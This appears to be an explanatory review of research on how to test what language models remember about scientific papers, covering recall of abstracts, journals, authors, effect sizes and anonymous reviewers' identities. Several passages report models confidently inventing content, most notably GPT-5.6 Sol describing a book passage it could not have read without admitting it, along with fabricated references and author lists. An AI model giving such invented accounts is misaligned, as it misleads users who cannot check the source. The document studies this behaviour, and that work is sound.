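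*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to estimate the chance of acceptance for 344 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, using either the original title and abstract or a thorough paraphrase. The models could still predict decisions from the paraphrase, and they almost never named the conference when asked. This suggests that they didn't need to recognize the wording, though a model might recognize a paper's ideas even after rewording.

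Models can also judge papers less accurately when they claim to recognize them. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the ICLR 2026 papers that it claimed to recognize in its reviews, including three that the conference had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. At its usual acceptance rates, it would have accepted about five. Its claims of recognition may partly reflect a favourable impression of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, accepted 5 of the 14 papers it claimed to recognize, as expected from its usual rates.

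### Whether GPT-5.5 tried to recall the abstracts

Konan and colleagues also gave the models a title and asked them to continue with the abstract. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which rates two texts from 0 to 1 based on the length of the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.004 or less in every group of papers, and none of its answers reached 0.5. Konan and colleagues conclude that the model recalled no content.

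But these scores are lower than an invented abstract would normally get, since any two texts on the same topic share common words and technical terms. In *Not too long do read* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss wrote short summaries of scientific papers that scored 0.23 on ROUGE-L against the papers' abstracts. *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, that guessed abstracts from titles instead of summarizing papers and scored about 0.32 on a form of ROUGE that may be more lenient.

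GPT-5.5's average score of 0.003 is lower than even refusals should get. A ten-word refusal that shared three ordinary words, in order, with a 200-word abstract would score about 0.03. If a real attempt scores about 0.2, GPT-5.5 would average 0.003 by attempting one or two of every 100 papers and returning empty answers for the rest.

GPT-5.5 most likely declined almost every time, perhaps with a single word or a blank answer. A fault in collecting or scoring the answers could also explain the low scores. The appendix includes the prompts for reviewing papers but not the one for continuing abstracts, so it doesn't show whether the model was allowed to decline. Gemini's scores were just as low.

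The test therefore gives little evidence about what GPT-5.5 remembered. Even with a full set of answers, it would have measured memory for wording more than for content, because a model that knew a paper's findings but described them in its own words could score no better than one that guessed. *Priced Guidance* (2026) avoids this by having another model score whether the recalled content matches the paper's meaning. A question about a numerical result would also be harder to answer by guessing. A positive control, such as the abstract of a famous paper, would have helped to show whether the prompt or the scoring was at fault.

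## Authors, journals and years: bibliographic facts about papers

GPT-5.5's near-zero scores on abstracts were hard to interpret because the model had probably declined to answer. A question about a paper's journal, year or authors has a short answer that a program can check against a database, so researchers can ask about thousands of papers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, without web search, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. He asked for each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation (usually a university) and number of citations. Most of the answers were wrong, and many of the right ones look like guesses.

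### Highly cited and uncited articles

Thelwall took the articles from Scopus, a database of academic publications. One set contained the most cited articles of the year, with a median of 784 citations, and another contained articles with no citations. The other eight sets each came from one large journal. He also tested GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, and five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the first two sets. The table gives the share of correct answers.

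| Model | Journal: uncited / highly cited | Year: uncited / highly cited | Affiliation: uncited / highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7% / 32.6% | 29.8% / 48.4% | 6.7% / 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4% / 56.8% | 21.5% / 57.0% | 8.0% / 18.5% |
| Five open-weight models | 1.2–2.7% / 23.8–39.6% | 3.8–17.1% / 27.3–38.0% | 0.0% / 5.9–14.8% |

The affiliation figures are generous, because Thelwall accepted an answer that matched the affiliation of any author, not just the first.

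Articles that cite a paper usually repeat its title and journal in their reference lists, so a model has more chances to learn the journal of a highly cited paper. Reference lists don't give affiliations, which may explain why GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose twelvefold for journals but only doubled for affiliations.

But highly cited articles also often appear in famous journals, so a model that names a famous journal whenever an abstract sounds important will often be right about them. GPT-4o mini's most common answer for the highly cited set was *Nature*. This habit gives no advantage among articles from the same journal, and Thelwall found no reliable link between citations and accuracy within single journals. In *Chemical Engineering Journal*, GPT-4o mini was less accurate about the more cited articles. For the journal's most cited article, which had 448 citations, it gave the wrong journal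 and year and estimated zero citations.

The figures for years are even harder to interpret because all the articles are from 2021, so a model that tends to answer "2021" will score well even if it learned nothing about them in training. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o mini on everything except the years of uncited articles, where it did worse. The year scores for those articles may largely reflect which years each model tends to guess.

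Thelwall asked whether models that rate the quality of research might be drawing on what they had learned about an article's reputation. He concludes that GPT-4o mini could rarely do this. Its citation estimates support his conclusion, since they were almost unrelated to the actual counts in the single-journal sets and only weakly related in the highly cited set. The conclusion is less certain for larger models, because GPT-4.1 could name the journal for more than half of the highly cited articles. A model might also have learned that an article was praised without being able to name its journal.

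### Guessing the journal from the topic

GPT-4o mini did best on *Physical Review B*, naming the right journal for 41.7% of its articles. It scored lower on the most cited articles of the year, although the *Physical Review B* articles had a median of only nine citations. It got 1.8% of the affiliations right for the same *Physical Review B* articles.

The topic explains most of this, because *Physical Review B* specializes in the physics of solids and other materials and is an obvious guess for an abstract on that subject. The model's most common answer, given for 2,505 of the 5,048 articles (50%), was *Physical Review Letters*, a sister journal that covers all of physics. About nine in ten of its answers named one of these two journals, and it chose the wrong one more often than the right one. If it had remembered many of the individual articles, it should have chosen between the two more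 accurately.

A model's score for one journal depends heavily on how often the model guesses that journal's name. It named the journal correctly for 18.4% of articles in *Nature Communications*, but it also often gave that name for articles from other journals. For articles in *Energies*, whose title is an ordinary word, it was right only 0.3% of the time and most often guessed *Renewable Energy*.

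If the model also answers "Physical Review B" for about 40% of similar articles that it cannot have learned, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the right answer is no evidence that the model learned the article in training.

### Shuffling the answers

GPT-4o mini matched 13.6% of the affiliations in the highly cited set, and it must have used something in the titles and abstracts to do so. To check whether it was only naming universities that produce many highly cited articles, Thelwall shuffled its answers at random among the articles. If it had been, the shuffled answers would have matched about as often as the originals, but only 1.2% did.

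A model may name the right institution without remembering the article. It can guess Makerere University from an abstract about malaria clinics in Kampala, and if it knows which laboratory leads a narrow field, it can name that laboratory for any paper in the field. Thelwall acknowledges that the model may have made the connection through the topic. A stricter control would swap answers only between articles on the same topic and from the same country. Articles published after the model's release would be an even better control.

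Shuffling the answers can't separate memory from guessing for the years. Every article is from 2021, so an answer of "2021" is correct for any of them, and the shuffled answers would score exactly as well as the originals. The same is true of the journal names in the single-journal sets.

### "Guess" and "report"

In an early version of the question, Thelwall asked the model to "report" the journal, year, affiliation and citations. It left many fields blank and sometimes replied that the title and abstract didn't contain the information. When he changed "report" to "guess", it filled them in.

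The model may have taken "report" as an instruction to extract facts from the text in front of it. "Guess" makes clear that the answer isn't there and that a wrong one is acceptable, which overrides some of the caution that models learn in post-training. It is therefore the better word for finding out how much a model knows, but some of the right answers will be lucky, so a control for guessing is essential. Thelwall tested the wording on only 25 articles and doesn't compare the accuracy of the two versions. The model may have answered less often when asked to "report", but more accurately.

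Even when told to guess, GPT-4o mini sometimes answered with a placeholder. "University of XYZ" was the affiliation it gave most often for several journals, and it gave this answer for 2,727 of the 11,593 articles from *IEEE Access*. GPT-4.1 never used this placeholder for the uncited articles, so the same instruction can produce different amounts of guessing in different models.

### Authors' names in newer models

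GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the open-weight models in the study are small, so the results understate how well the best models of late 2026 would do. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on author names, which are harder to guess. It gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields and asked who wrote them. All the papers were from 2019 or earlier, long before the models' training ended.

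For papers with at most two citations, 98% of the author names the models gave were wrong. The share fell to 90% for papers with 65 to 128 citations, 70% for those with 513 to 1,024, and 24% for those with more than 4,096. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. On a measure that counts both invented and missing names, its error rate for the most cited papers was 17%, compared with 36% for the other two models.

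Zhong and colleagues also checked whether citations are a fair measure of how often a paper appears in training data. They searched for each paper's title together with its first author in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data. Papers with at most two citations had 0.02 matches on average, and papers with more than 4,096 citations had 661. The search misses mentions that differ in capitalization or punctuation, so the true numbers are higher, but matches clearly increase with citations.

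A model's failure to name a paper's authors is therefore very weak evidence that the paper was absent from training. Of the 1.9 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample, 79% had fewer than 33 citations. For papers with so few citations, at least 94% of the author names the models gave were wrong. A correct list of several uncommon names is much better evidence that the model learned something about the paper, though the names could have come from a single reference list. Models also guess some names correctly, as happened with the four alignment papers.

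The prompt demanded a list of names and nothing else, so the models had no way to decline. For papers with a single author, they gave an average of 2.5 names. A chatbot that is free to answer "I don't know" would invent fewer names.

Newer models have probably learned more of these facts. In Guo's test, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author for nearly half of the ICLR 2026 papers, most of which can't have had many citations yet. ICLR is a prominent conference in a field that people discuss heavily online, so the result may not hold for ordinary chemistry or medical papers.

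### Which facts a model learns first

Zhong and colleagues found that models recall the start of an author list best. In answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. We would expect this if much of the knowledge comes from citations, which often shorten a long list to the first author and "et al."

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) compared more kinds of fact. He asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, with a full reference for each, rather than asking about papers he had chosen. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist.

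The references were more accurate for papers with more citations. Niimi estimates that the model starts to shift from inventing references to recalling them at about 90 citations, and finds nearly perfect references from about 1,250. Titles and first authors improved first. Co-authors and journals were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the number of citations.

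*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which has more than 12,000 citations, introduced a popular method for letting a model look up documents. GPT-4.1 gave the paper's title and first six authors correctly, but got the year, venue, volume and pages wrong.

Niimi's prompt may have caused the wrong years in the model's references, since it asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 filled in as the year. That is a simpler explanation than his suggestion that the model estimates when a paper's topic was popular instead of recalling the paper's year. All four of the faulty references he sets beside the real ones are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. At least two of the wrong volume numbers also fit 2023, so a wrong year may have led to a wrong volume. The model might have answered much better if asked directly when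 a given paper appeared.

The comparison between facts also leaves out the 15 perfect references, so it includes a famous paper only if the model made a mistake about it. This makes the harder facts look less dependent on citations than they are. The broad order is still plausible, because people writing about a paper mention its title and first author far more often than its page numbers.

### Multiple-choice questions

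Models identify a paper's authors much more accurately when they can choose from a list. Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o four sets of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with at most two citations, it chose correctly about 84% of the time, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided. The researchers conclude that the model has learned far more about authors than it can produce.

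GPT-4o could answer correctly without having learned anything about the paper, by picking the most believable team of authors. Zhong and colleagues built the wrong options by drawing names at random from the same scientific field, which puts together people who would be unlikely to collaborate. A real team is more likely to share a country or a speciality, and the speciality may match the title.

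Zhong and colleagues also tried harder options. In one version, each wrong list replaced only one of the true authors, and the model did about as well as before. But if each wrong list replaced a different author, the model could find the correct list without knowing the paper, because it would be the only one whose names all appear in the others. In another version, the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author. Accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance, which is better evidence of knowledge. Running the same test on papers published after GPT-4o's release would show how much of that accuracy comes from guessing.

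Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, propose measuring the impact of research by testing what language models remember about papers. They reason that people discuss important papers more, so models should remember them better. They gave 17 open-weight models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models' combined scores had a very weak rank correlation with the papers' citations (0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings are identical).

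Even this weak relationship may not come from memory. The sample question about titles is "Which of the following is the title of the paper", followed by the paper's title, so a model could answer it by copying. If Shen and colleagues worded the real questions this way, about a quarter of the test measured whether the models could match two strings of text. The printed version may be a mistake, but then it is unclear how the real questions identified the paper.

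The scores suggest that the questions were easy to guess. The best predictor of citations was a version of Meta's Llama with only three billion weights. For papers that nobody had cited, it answered 32% of the questions correctly, got 33% wrong and declined most of the rest. When it answered, it was right about half the time, whereas random guessing among four or five options would be right 20–25% of the time. A model that small is unlikely to remember so much about uncited papers.

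Scores on the author questions had the strongest link with citations, but the wrong options were the names of prominent researchers. A model that always picks the most familiar name will be right only when the paper's own authors are famous. Because famous authors' papers are also cited more, the model's scores will correlate with citations even if it has never processed any of the papers.

Shen and colleagues' main argument for memory is that the correlation was higher for papers from 2024 (0.19) than for those from 2023 (0.06). The 2024 papers had few citations when the models were trained, so the models can't simply have learned which papers were highly cited. But Shen and colleagues report that training ended as early as May 2024 for some models, before some of these papers can have appeared. A stronger correlation for papers that some models could not have learned would suggest that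 the models were guessing. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 134 papers from 2024.

In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested models' memory of papers by asking eight open-weight models why one paper cites another, given only the two author lists. If the models recognized well-known papers from their authors, they should have done better when the cited paper had more citations, but they did not. However, they did so badly overall that there was little success that memory could explain.

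### Why models invent bibliographic facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o output "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002, DeepSeek's model output "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", dated 2005, and Meta's Llama output "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", dated 2007. All three titles are believable for a dissertation in his field, but the titles and years are all wrong. He finished in 2001.

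Pretraining data contains thousands of dissertation titles, so a model learns what they look like, but a particular title may appear only once or not at all. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, also can't be inferred from anything else, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors. They turn the model into a judge of whether statements are true, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then imagine testing this judge on an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones. For a model whose probabilities are broadly realistic, as they tend to be after pretraining, they show that roughly:

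share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also generate many false ones. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The number that appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the data.

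A model can't infer a paper's page and volume numbers from its title, just as it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. The journal is easier to guess because it partly depends on the topic.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most of the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining, so developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

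### Asking for the authors several times

Answers that change from one attempt to the next are a sign that a model is making them up. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this as a test in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had models such as GPT-4 suggest titles of computer science papers and books, then searched the web to see which existed. Of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, 47% did not. They also asked the same model who wrote each one, in three separate conversations, and measured how far the answers agreed. The idea came from the way detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories.

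For a random pair of one real and one invented title, GPT-4's answers about the authors agreed with each other more for the real title about 88% of the time. Asking ten times whether the title existed and counting the yes answers did about as well, at 89%. For two weaker models, comparing the answers about authors worked better than asking whether the title existed. Combining both methods worked best for every model.

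Comparing answers across conversations fails when the title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three conversations attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. Repeating the question can show that a model answers consistently, but not whether it learned the answer from the document or worked it out from the title.

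## Main findings and exact figures: what models recall of a paper's content

A model can learn a paper's title and authors from a reference list without learning what the paper found. To test whether it knows the content, a questioner can ask for the gist, such as whether a treatment worked, or for a specific detail, such as how large the effect was. Models do much better on the gist. But they also do well on the gist of papers they can't have learned, because they can predict many results from the question alone.

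### Effect sizes for 14 recognized papers

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science, to see whether it would arrive at the published results. The studies came out between 2009 and 2018, so the model might have remembered some results instead of calculating them. To check, the team gave it each paper's reference and one claim from the paper, without the data, and asked:

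1. whether it knew the paper (yes, uncertain or no)
2. if yes, what the paper found about the claim
3. if yes, whether the effect was positive, negative or null
4. if yes, the main test statistic, with its type, value, degrees of freedom and sample size
5. how confident it was, from 1 to 10

The prompt told the model not to guess and to write "unknown" wherever it didn't know.

Opus 4.7 claimed to know 14 of the 180 papers. The team compared its answers with the published results on a common scale, Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If tired nurses make an average of 12 errors a year, rested nurses make 10, and the standard deviation is 4, *d* is 0.5. The team looked for answers within 0.05 and within 0.20 of the published value, and found none.

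The prompt asked for a test statistic, from which *d* can be calculated. For a t-test on two equal groups with *n* participants in total, the formula is approximately:

*d* = 2*t* / √*n*

If a model correctly recalled *t* = 3 for a study of 100 people but gave the sample size as 400, it would get 0.3 instead of 0.6. One wrong detail can therefore put the answer outside even the broad range.

If the model gave a number for all 14 papers, 14 misses would suggest that its true success rate is below about 20%, because at a 20% rate it would miss all 14 only about 4% of the time. Effects in the social sciences tend to be modest, so even a guess should sometimes come within 0.20. The model may therefore have declined to give a figure for most papers, rather than remembered the wrong figures. Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how often it gave a figure.

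The test also can't show how much of the gist the model remembered. The team doesn't report whether the model gave the right direction, and a right answer would have meant little because the direction was already in the prompt's claim. The team asked for findings only if the model first answered yes, so the test doesn't show what it could have answered about the other 166 papers. The instruction not to guess may have suppressed some answers, as the word "report" did in Thelwall's test.

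Some of the 14 claims may be false alarms, since the team didn't ask about any papers published after the model's release. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often claimed to remember conference decisions that it then got wrong. But Holtdirk and colleagues warn that a model could benefit from having learned a paper even if it can't recall the result, for example by writing more suitable analysis code.

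### Predicting results from the question

A better test of gist leaves the direction of the effect out of the question and includes papers that the model can't know. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) turned each of 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol into a question that described the data, the possible cause and the outcome without hinting at the result. The model had to predict the effect's direction, size and statistical significance, and state whether it already knew the finding.

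GPT-6 Sol labeled 85% of the findings as unknown to it and the rest as uncertain. Where the papers reported an effect, it still got both the direction and the significance right 83% of the time. It did badly where the papers found no significant effect, because it usually predicted an effect there too. About half of its numerical guesses fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval.

These are false alarm rates, so they limit how strong a right answer can be as evidence that the model learned the paper. Even if a model perfectly recalled every paper it had learned, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1 divided by the false alarm rate.

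| Right answer | How often GPT-6 Sol gave it for papers it could not have learned | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and significance of an effect | 83% | 1.2 |
| A number inside the confidence interval | 52% | 1.9 |
| A null result | 16% | 6.3 |

If this model gives the correct direction of a result, that is therefore almost no evidence that it learned a paper of this kind. Correctly giving a null result is stronger evidence, because the model so rarely predicts one.

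The numerical test was lenient. One of the studies reported an odds ratio of 0.92 (interval 0.83 to 1.03) for the link between blood magnesium and depression, and any guess in that range would have counted as correct. Far fewer lucky guesses would pass if the test required exactly 0.92.

The model matched 95% of the effects for which it answered that it was unsure whether it knew them, compared with 81% of those it answered that it did not know. All the papers were too new to be in its training data, so its uncertainty probably reflected how obvious the findings were. A model might likewise claim to recognize an older paper because the paper's conclusion sounds familiar.

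Choosing questions that one model can't guess doesn't stop another model from guessing them. For their main benchmark, Li and colleagues favoured findings that GPT-6 Sol had failed to predict, but GPT-6 Astra, without any data, still passed 51% of the 25 tasks they kept.

Models show the same weakness on published null results that they could have learned in training. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to predict the results of economics and finance studies, most of them from well before the models' training cutoffs. For each study, the models read a description of the setting, a cause and an outcome, then chose between a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. On the economics questions, they identified 80% of positive effects and 66% of negative effects, but only 18% of null results. In finance, they identified 10% of null results.

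If the models had mostly been recalling the studies, null results should not have been so much harder for them. The pattern looks more like prediction, though people also write less about null results, which would make them harder to recall. The averages include some very small models, so the largest ones may recall more than the averages suggest.

### Naming the paper behind a finding

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the studies. They took 68 questions, each from a different paper, and asked the models for the paper's title, an author and the journal. The models received the setting, cause and outcome but not the result, and had no access to search tools.

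Some descriptions clearly identify one study. For example, one benchmark question concerns a minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05. Many economists would recognize this as New Jersey's 1992 increase, which David Card and Alan Krueger made famous.

| Models | All three facts right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% |
| Average of 12 closed models | 22.7% |
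| Average of 7 open models | 0.6% |

Requiring all three facts guards against lucky guesses. The journal was fairly easy to guess because all the papers came from eight leading journals. The open model Qwen3 32B named the right journal for 19% of the papers but the right title for only 7%.

The open models probably did worse because they were small, with one billion to 70 billion weights. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) evaluated 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall improves with the number of weights and the amount of training text on the topic. Among 16 models from four families, these two factors explained 60% of the differences in recall.

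The closed models' scores may differ partly because some models were more cautious, since an answer of "unknown" counted as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified most of the papers here, although it had claimed to remember almost no conference decisions. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed models the materials from 175 published psychology experiments and asked for the papers' titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did best on that test, giving 17% of the titles exactly, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

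Models were not reliably better at predicting a paper's result when they could name the paper. For each model in the economics test, the correlation between naming the source and answering correctly was between −0.12 and 0.14, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 68 questions, the researchers could easily have missed a weak link. Wu and colleagues also found no significant link between how closely a model recalled a paper's title and how well its answers matched the human participants' answers.

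Memory may still have helped. Lee and colleagues caution that a model can fail to identify a source and still have learned its findings. A textbook or newspaper article may describe what happened to jobs in New Jersey without giving the paper's title, and a model trained on that text could learn the result but not where it came from. The papers that a model can't name may therefore include many whose findings it knows, which would hide any benefit from memory.

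In a classic experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) gave the experiment to several models and asked whether they recognized the source. One model identified it in every run and another in only 5% of runs, but both reproduced Knobe's result almost perfectly. The second model may have worked out how people would respond, or it may have learned about the effect without being able to name its source.

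Papers published after the cutoff avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues tested models on 101 questions about such papers, using a version of the task that first gives the model the result of a related study. The closed models averaged 73%, down from 78% on the main set, while the open models scored one percentage point higher than on the main set. Memory may explain some of the closed models' drop, but the two sets also contained different kinds of study.

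### Questions that sound as if someone has studied them

Models can also recall that a study exists without being able to describe its results. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this with 40 questions that had a published answer. For each question, he gave the models four papers on the same topic, leaving out the one that answered it, and asked whether researchers had already studied the question. When they had to choose yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered yes for 68% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 55%.

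The models weren't answering yes to everything. Zyskind changed one or two important parts of each question, such as the method or the outcome, then searched for studies that answered the new version and found none. Astra answered yes to these altered questions 5% of the time and Sonnet 15%.

Much of this knowledge came from memory. In a separate check, Zyskind gave the models no papers or search tools and asked them which work answered each original question.

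| Model | Could it name the missing paper? | Questions | Answered that the question had been studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 26 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 14 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 28 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 12 | 25% |

When a model answered yes for a paper it couldn't name, it may have guessed, or it may have learned about the research but not the paper's title. Each model gave only three such answers, too few to tell.

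Free-form answers were much less reliable than a forced yes or no. Zyskind took 40 more questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference, all of which appeared after the models' training, and let the models search the earlier literature. Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it typically acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having mostly answered it. In one case, GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially" and then answered no when it had to choose.

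Plausible wording alone produced some of these answers. Zyskind made up unstudied questions by combining real scientific terms that rarely or never appear together in published papers. The models' ordinary answers treated 1% of the nonsensical combinations, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones as at least partly studied. When asked separately for a yes-or-no judgment, the models correctly called 98–100% of the same questions unstudied.

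If a model is asked for a paper's main finding and describes what "prior work" has shown, it may be summarizing neighbouring studies. The summary may fit the paper well because papers on one topic often agree, so the person asking can easily mistake it for memory of the paper. A scorer should give credit only for something that distinguishes the paper from its neighbours. It also helps to ask for a yes or no before asking for a description.

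### A biography that the model had not read

In August 2026 someone tried a similar test on a book that almost certainly isn't in any model's training data. *Doctor Fry*, by Derek Winterbottom, is a biography of Thomas Fry, who was headmaster of Berkhamsted School in England from 1888 to 1910 and then Dean of Lincoln. The publisher printed 2,000 copies in 1977. The tester found one in a second-hand bookshop but could find no digital version.

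Models answered questions about Fry's life well, using facts scattered around the web, so the tester asked about the book instead. The tester said they were reading the book and had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, then asked what the model thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the description was "slightly generous". It found online that Fry had played for his school's team in 1869 and 1870, and concluded that he was a competent but not exceptional cricketer. It added that Winterbottom admired Fry and used cricket to present him as energetic and athletic. According to the tester, almost everything it wrote about the description was wrong. It never mentioned that it couldn't read the book, and more reasoning time made little difference.

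Because the model searched the web, its correct facts about Fry's life aren't evidence of what it learned in training. The search also gave it real facts about Fry's cricket and the author's attitude, so it only had to invent the link between them to produce a convincing answer. Anyone who hadn't read the book would find it hard to tell that the link was invented.

The question also falsely presupposed that the model had read the passage, since it asked for an opinion on it. A more neutral question would be "Do you know what Winterbottom wrote about Fry's cricket?", which the model can answer "no".

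The tester asked again, this time requesting humility and no unsupported claims. Only one version of the model, on a low reasoning setting, replied that it couldn't access the text. The others mostly added words such as "tentative". This suggests that the wording wasn't the only cause, although the second prompt was still written as if the model had read the passage. Giving a model the option not to answer doesn't always help either. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from their economics questions and added "Unknown" as an option, GPT-4o chose it less than 10% of the time.

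The tester hasn't published what the book says about Fry's cricket, so that the question will still work on future models. Readers therefore can't check how wrong the answer was. The test was also only one question about one book, so it shows that a model can invent a convincing passage but not how often this happens.

### A set of questions about one paper

A good set of questions starts with facts anyone could guess and moves towards facts only a reader of the paper would know. The table follows this order for the paper by Holtdirk and colleagues.

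| Question | Correct answer | What a right answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| What is the paper about? | Whether language models can check published results by reanalysing the data | Almost nothing, because the title gives it away |
| Did Claude Opus 4.7 usually reach the same conclusion as the original study? | Yes, in 80% of studies | Very little, unless the model also gives the figure |
| How often did it come within 0.05 of the original effect size? | In 24% of studies | The model probably learned the abstract or a text that quotes it |
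| Did it do better with a prompt that encouraged scepticism or support for the claim? | Scepticism: 28%, against 24% | Little without the figures, since there are only two options |
| What happened when the team removed the methods section? | Almost nothing: the share stayed at 24% | Fairly good evidence, because most people would expect it to do worse |
| How many of the 6,300 runs gave implausibly large effects, and what went wrong in nine of them? | Twenty; in nine, the model reported the result of a Wilcoxon test as a z-score | Strong evidence that the model learned the full text or a very detailed account of it |
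| What did the team find when it reanalysed the medical trials? | The paper covers no medical trials | A correction suggests some knowledge of the paper, or a sensible guess from the title |

A model that can't answer the first question has probably misunderstood it or declined, since the title alone gives the answer. Failing to give the 24% figure is weak evidence that the model didn't learn the paper, and failing to explain the nine faulty runs is almost no evidence. If the model invents results for the medical trials, the questioner should trust its other answers less, especially the ones that are easy to guess.

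The questioner should put each question in a new conversation, because some questions give away parts of the answers to others. For example, asking about effect sizes reveals that the paper measured them. The questioner should also ask the model for its best guess and whether it knows the answer. Then a cautious model still reveals what it has learned, and the questioner can compare its claims of knowledge with its accuracy.

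The models tested in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, can serve as negative controls because they must have existed before the paper did. If they also answer that removing the methods section made no difference, the answer is easier to guess than it looks, and the question should count for less. The model under test should have training data that extends well beyond June 2026, when the team registered its study plan.

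Suppose, using made-up rates, that the older models give the 24% figure in 2% of attempts, and that models known to have learned similar abstracts recall such a figure in 30%. A right answer would then multiply the odds that a model had learned the abstract by 15, while a wrong answer would lower those odds by less than a third.

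## Asking a model how well it knows an author

Models have been unreliable when asked which papers they remember, as with GPT-5.5's claims about conference decisions. They do better when asked about a person. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models only a name and asked how familiar they were with it. The answers predicted fairly well whether the same models could recognize that person's writing.

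### A rating and a separate test

In the recognition test, a model received a single text and had to name its author. It had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. For the familiarity rating, it received only a person's name or username and rated how well it knew them from 0 to 3. The team asked for each rating twice, in independent calls, and averaged the two answers.

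The largest set of texts was 15,136 reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers, of papers submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé, a member of the team, had access because he had helped run the conference, and he did this part of the study alone so that his colleagues wouldn't see the reviews. The other texts included 1,258 Reddit comments, 206 stories, 1,559 signed journal reviews and 120 papers on language technology. These other texts all appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus can't have learned them in training.

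Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews and the username for 31% of the Reddit comments. Opus 5.5 named 49% and 17%, respectively. When Daumé also gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. That is close to the maximum possible, which was 84% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

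### How well the ratings predicted recognition

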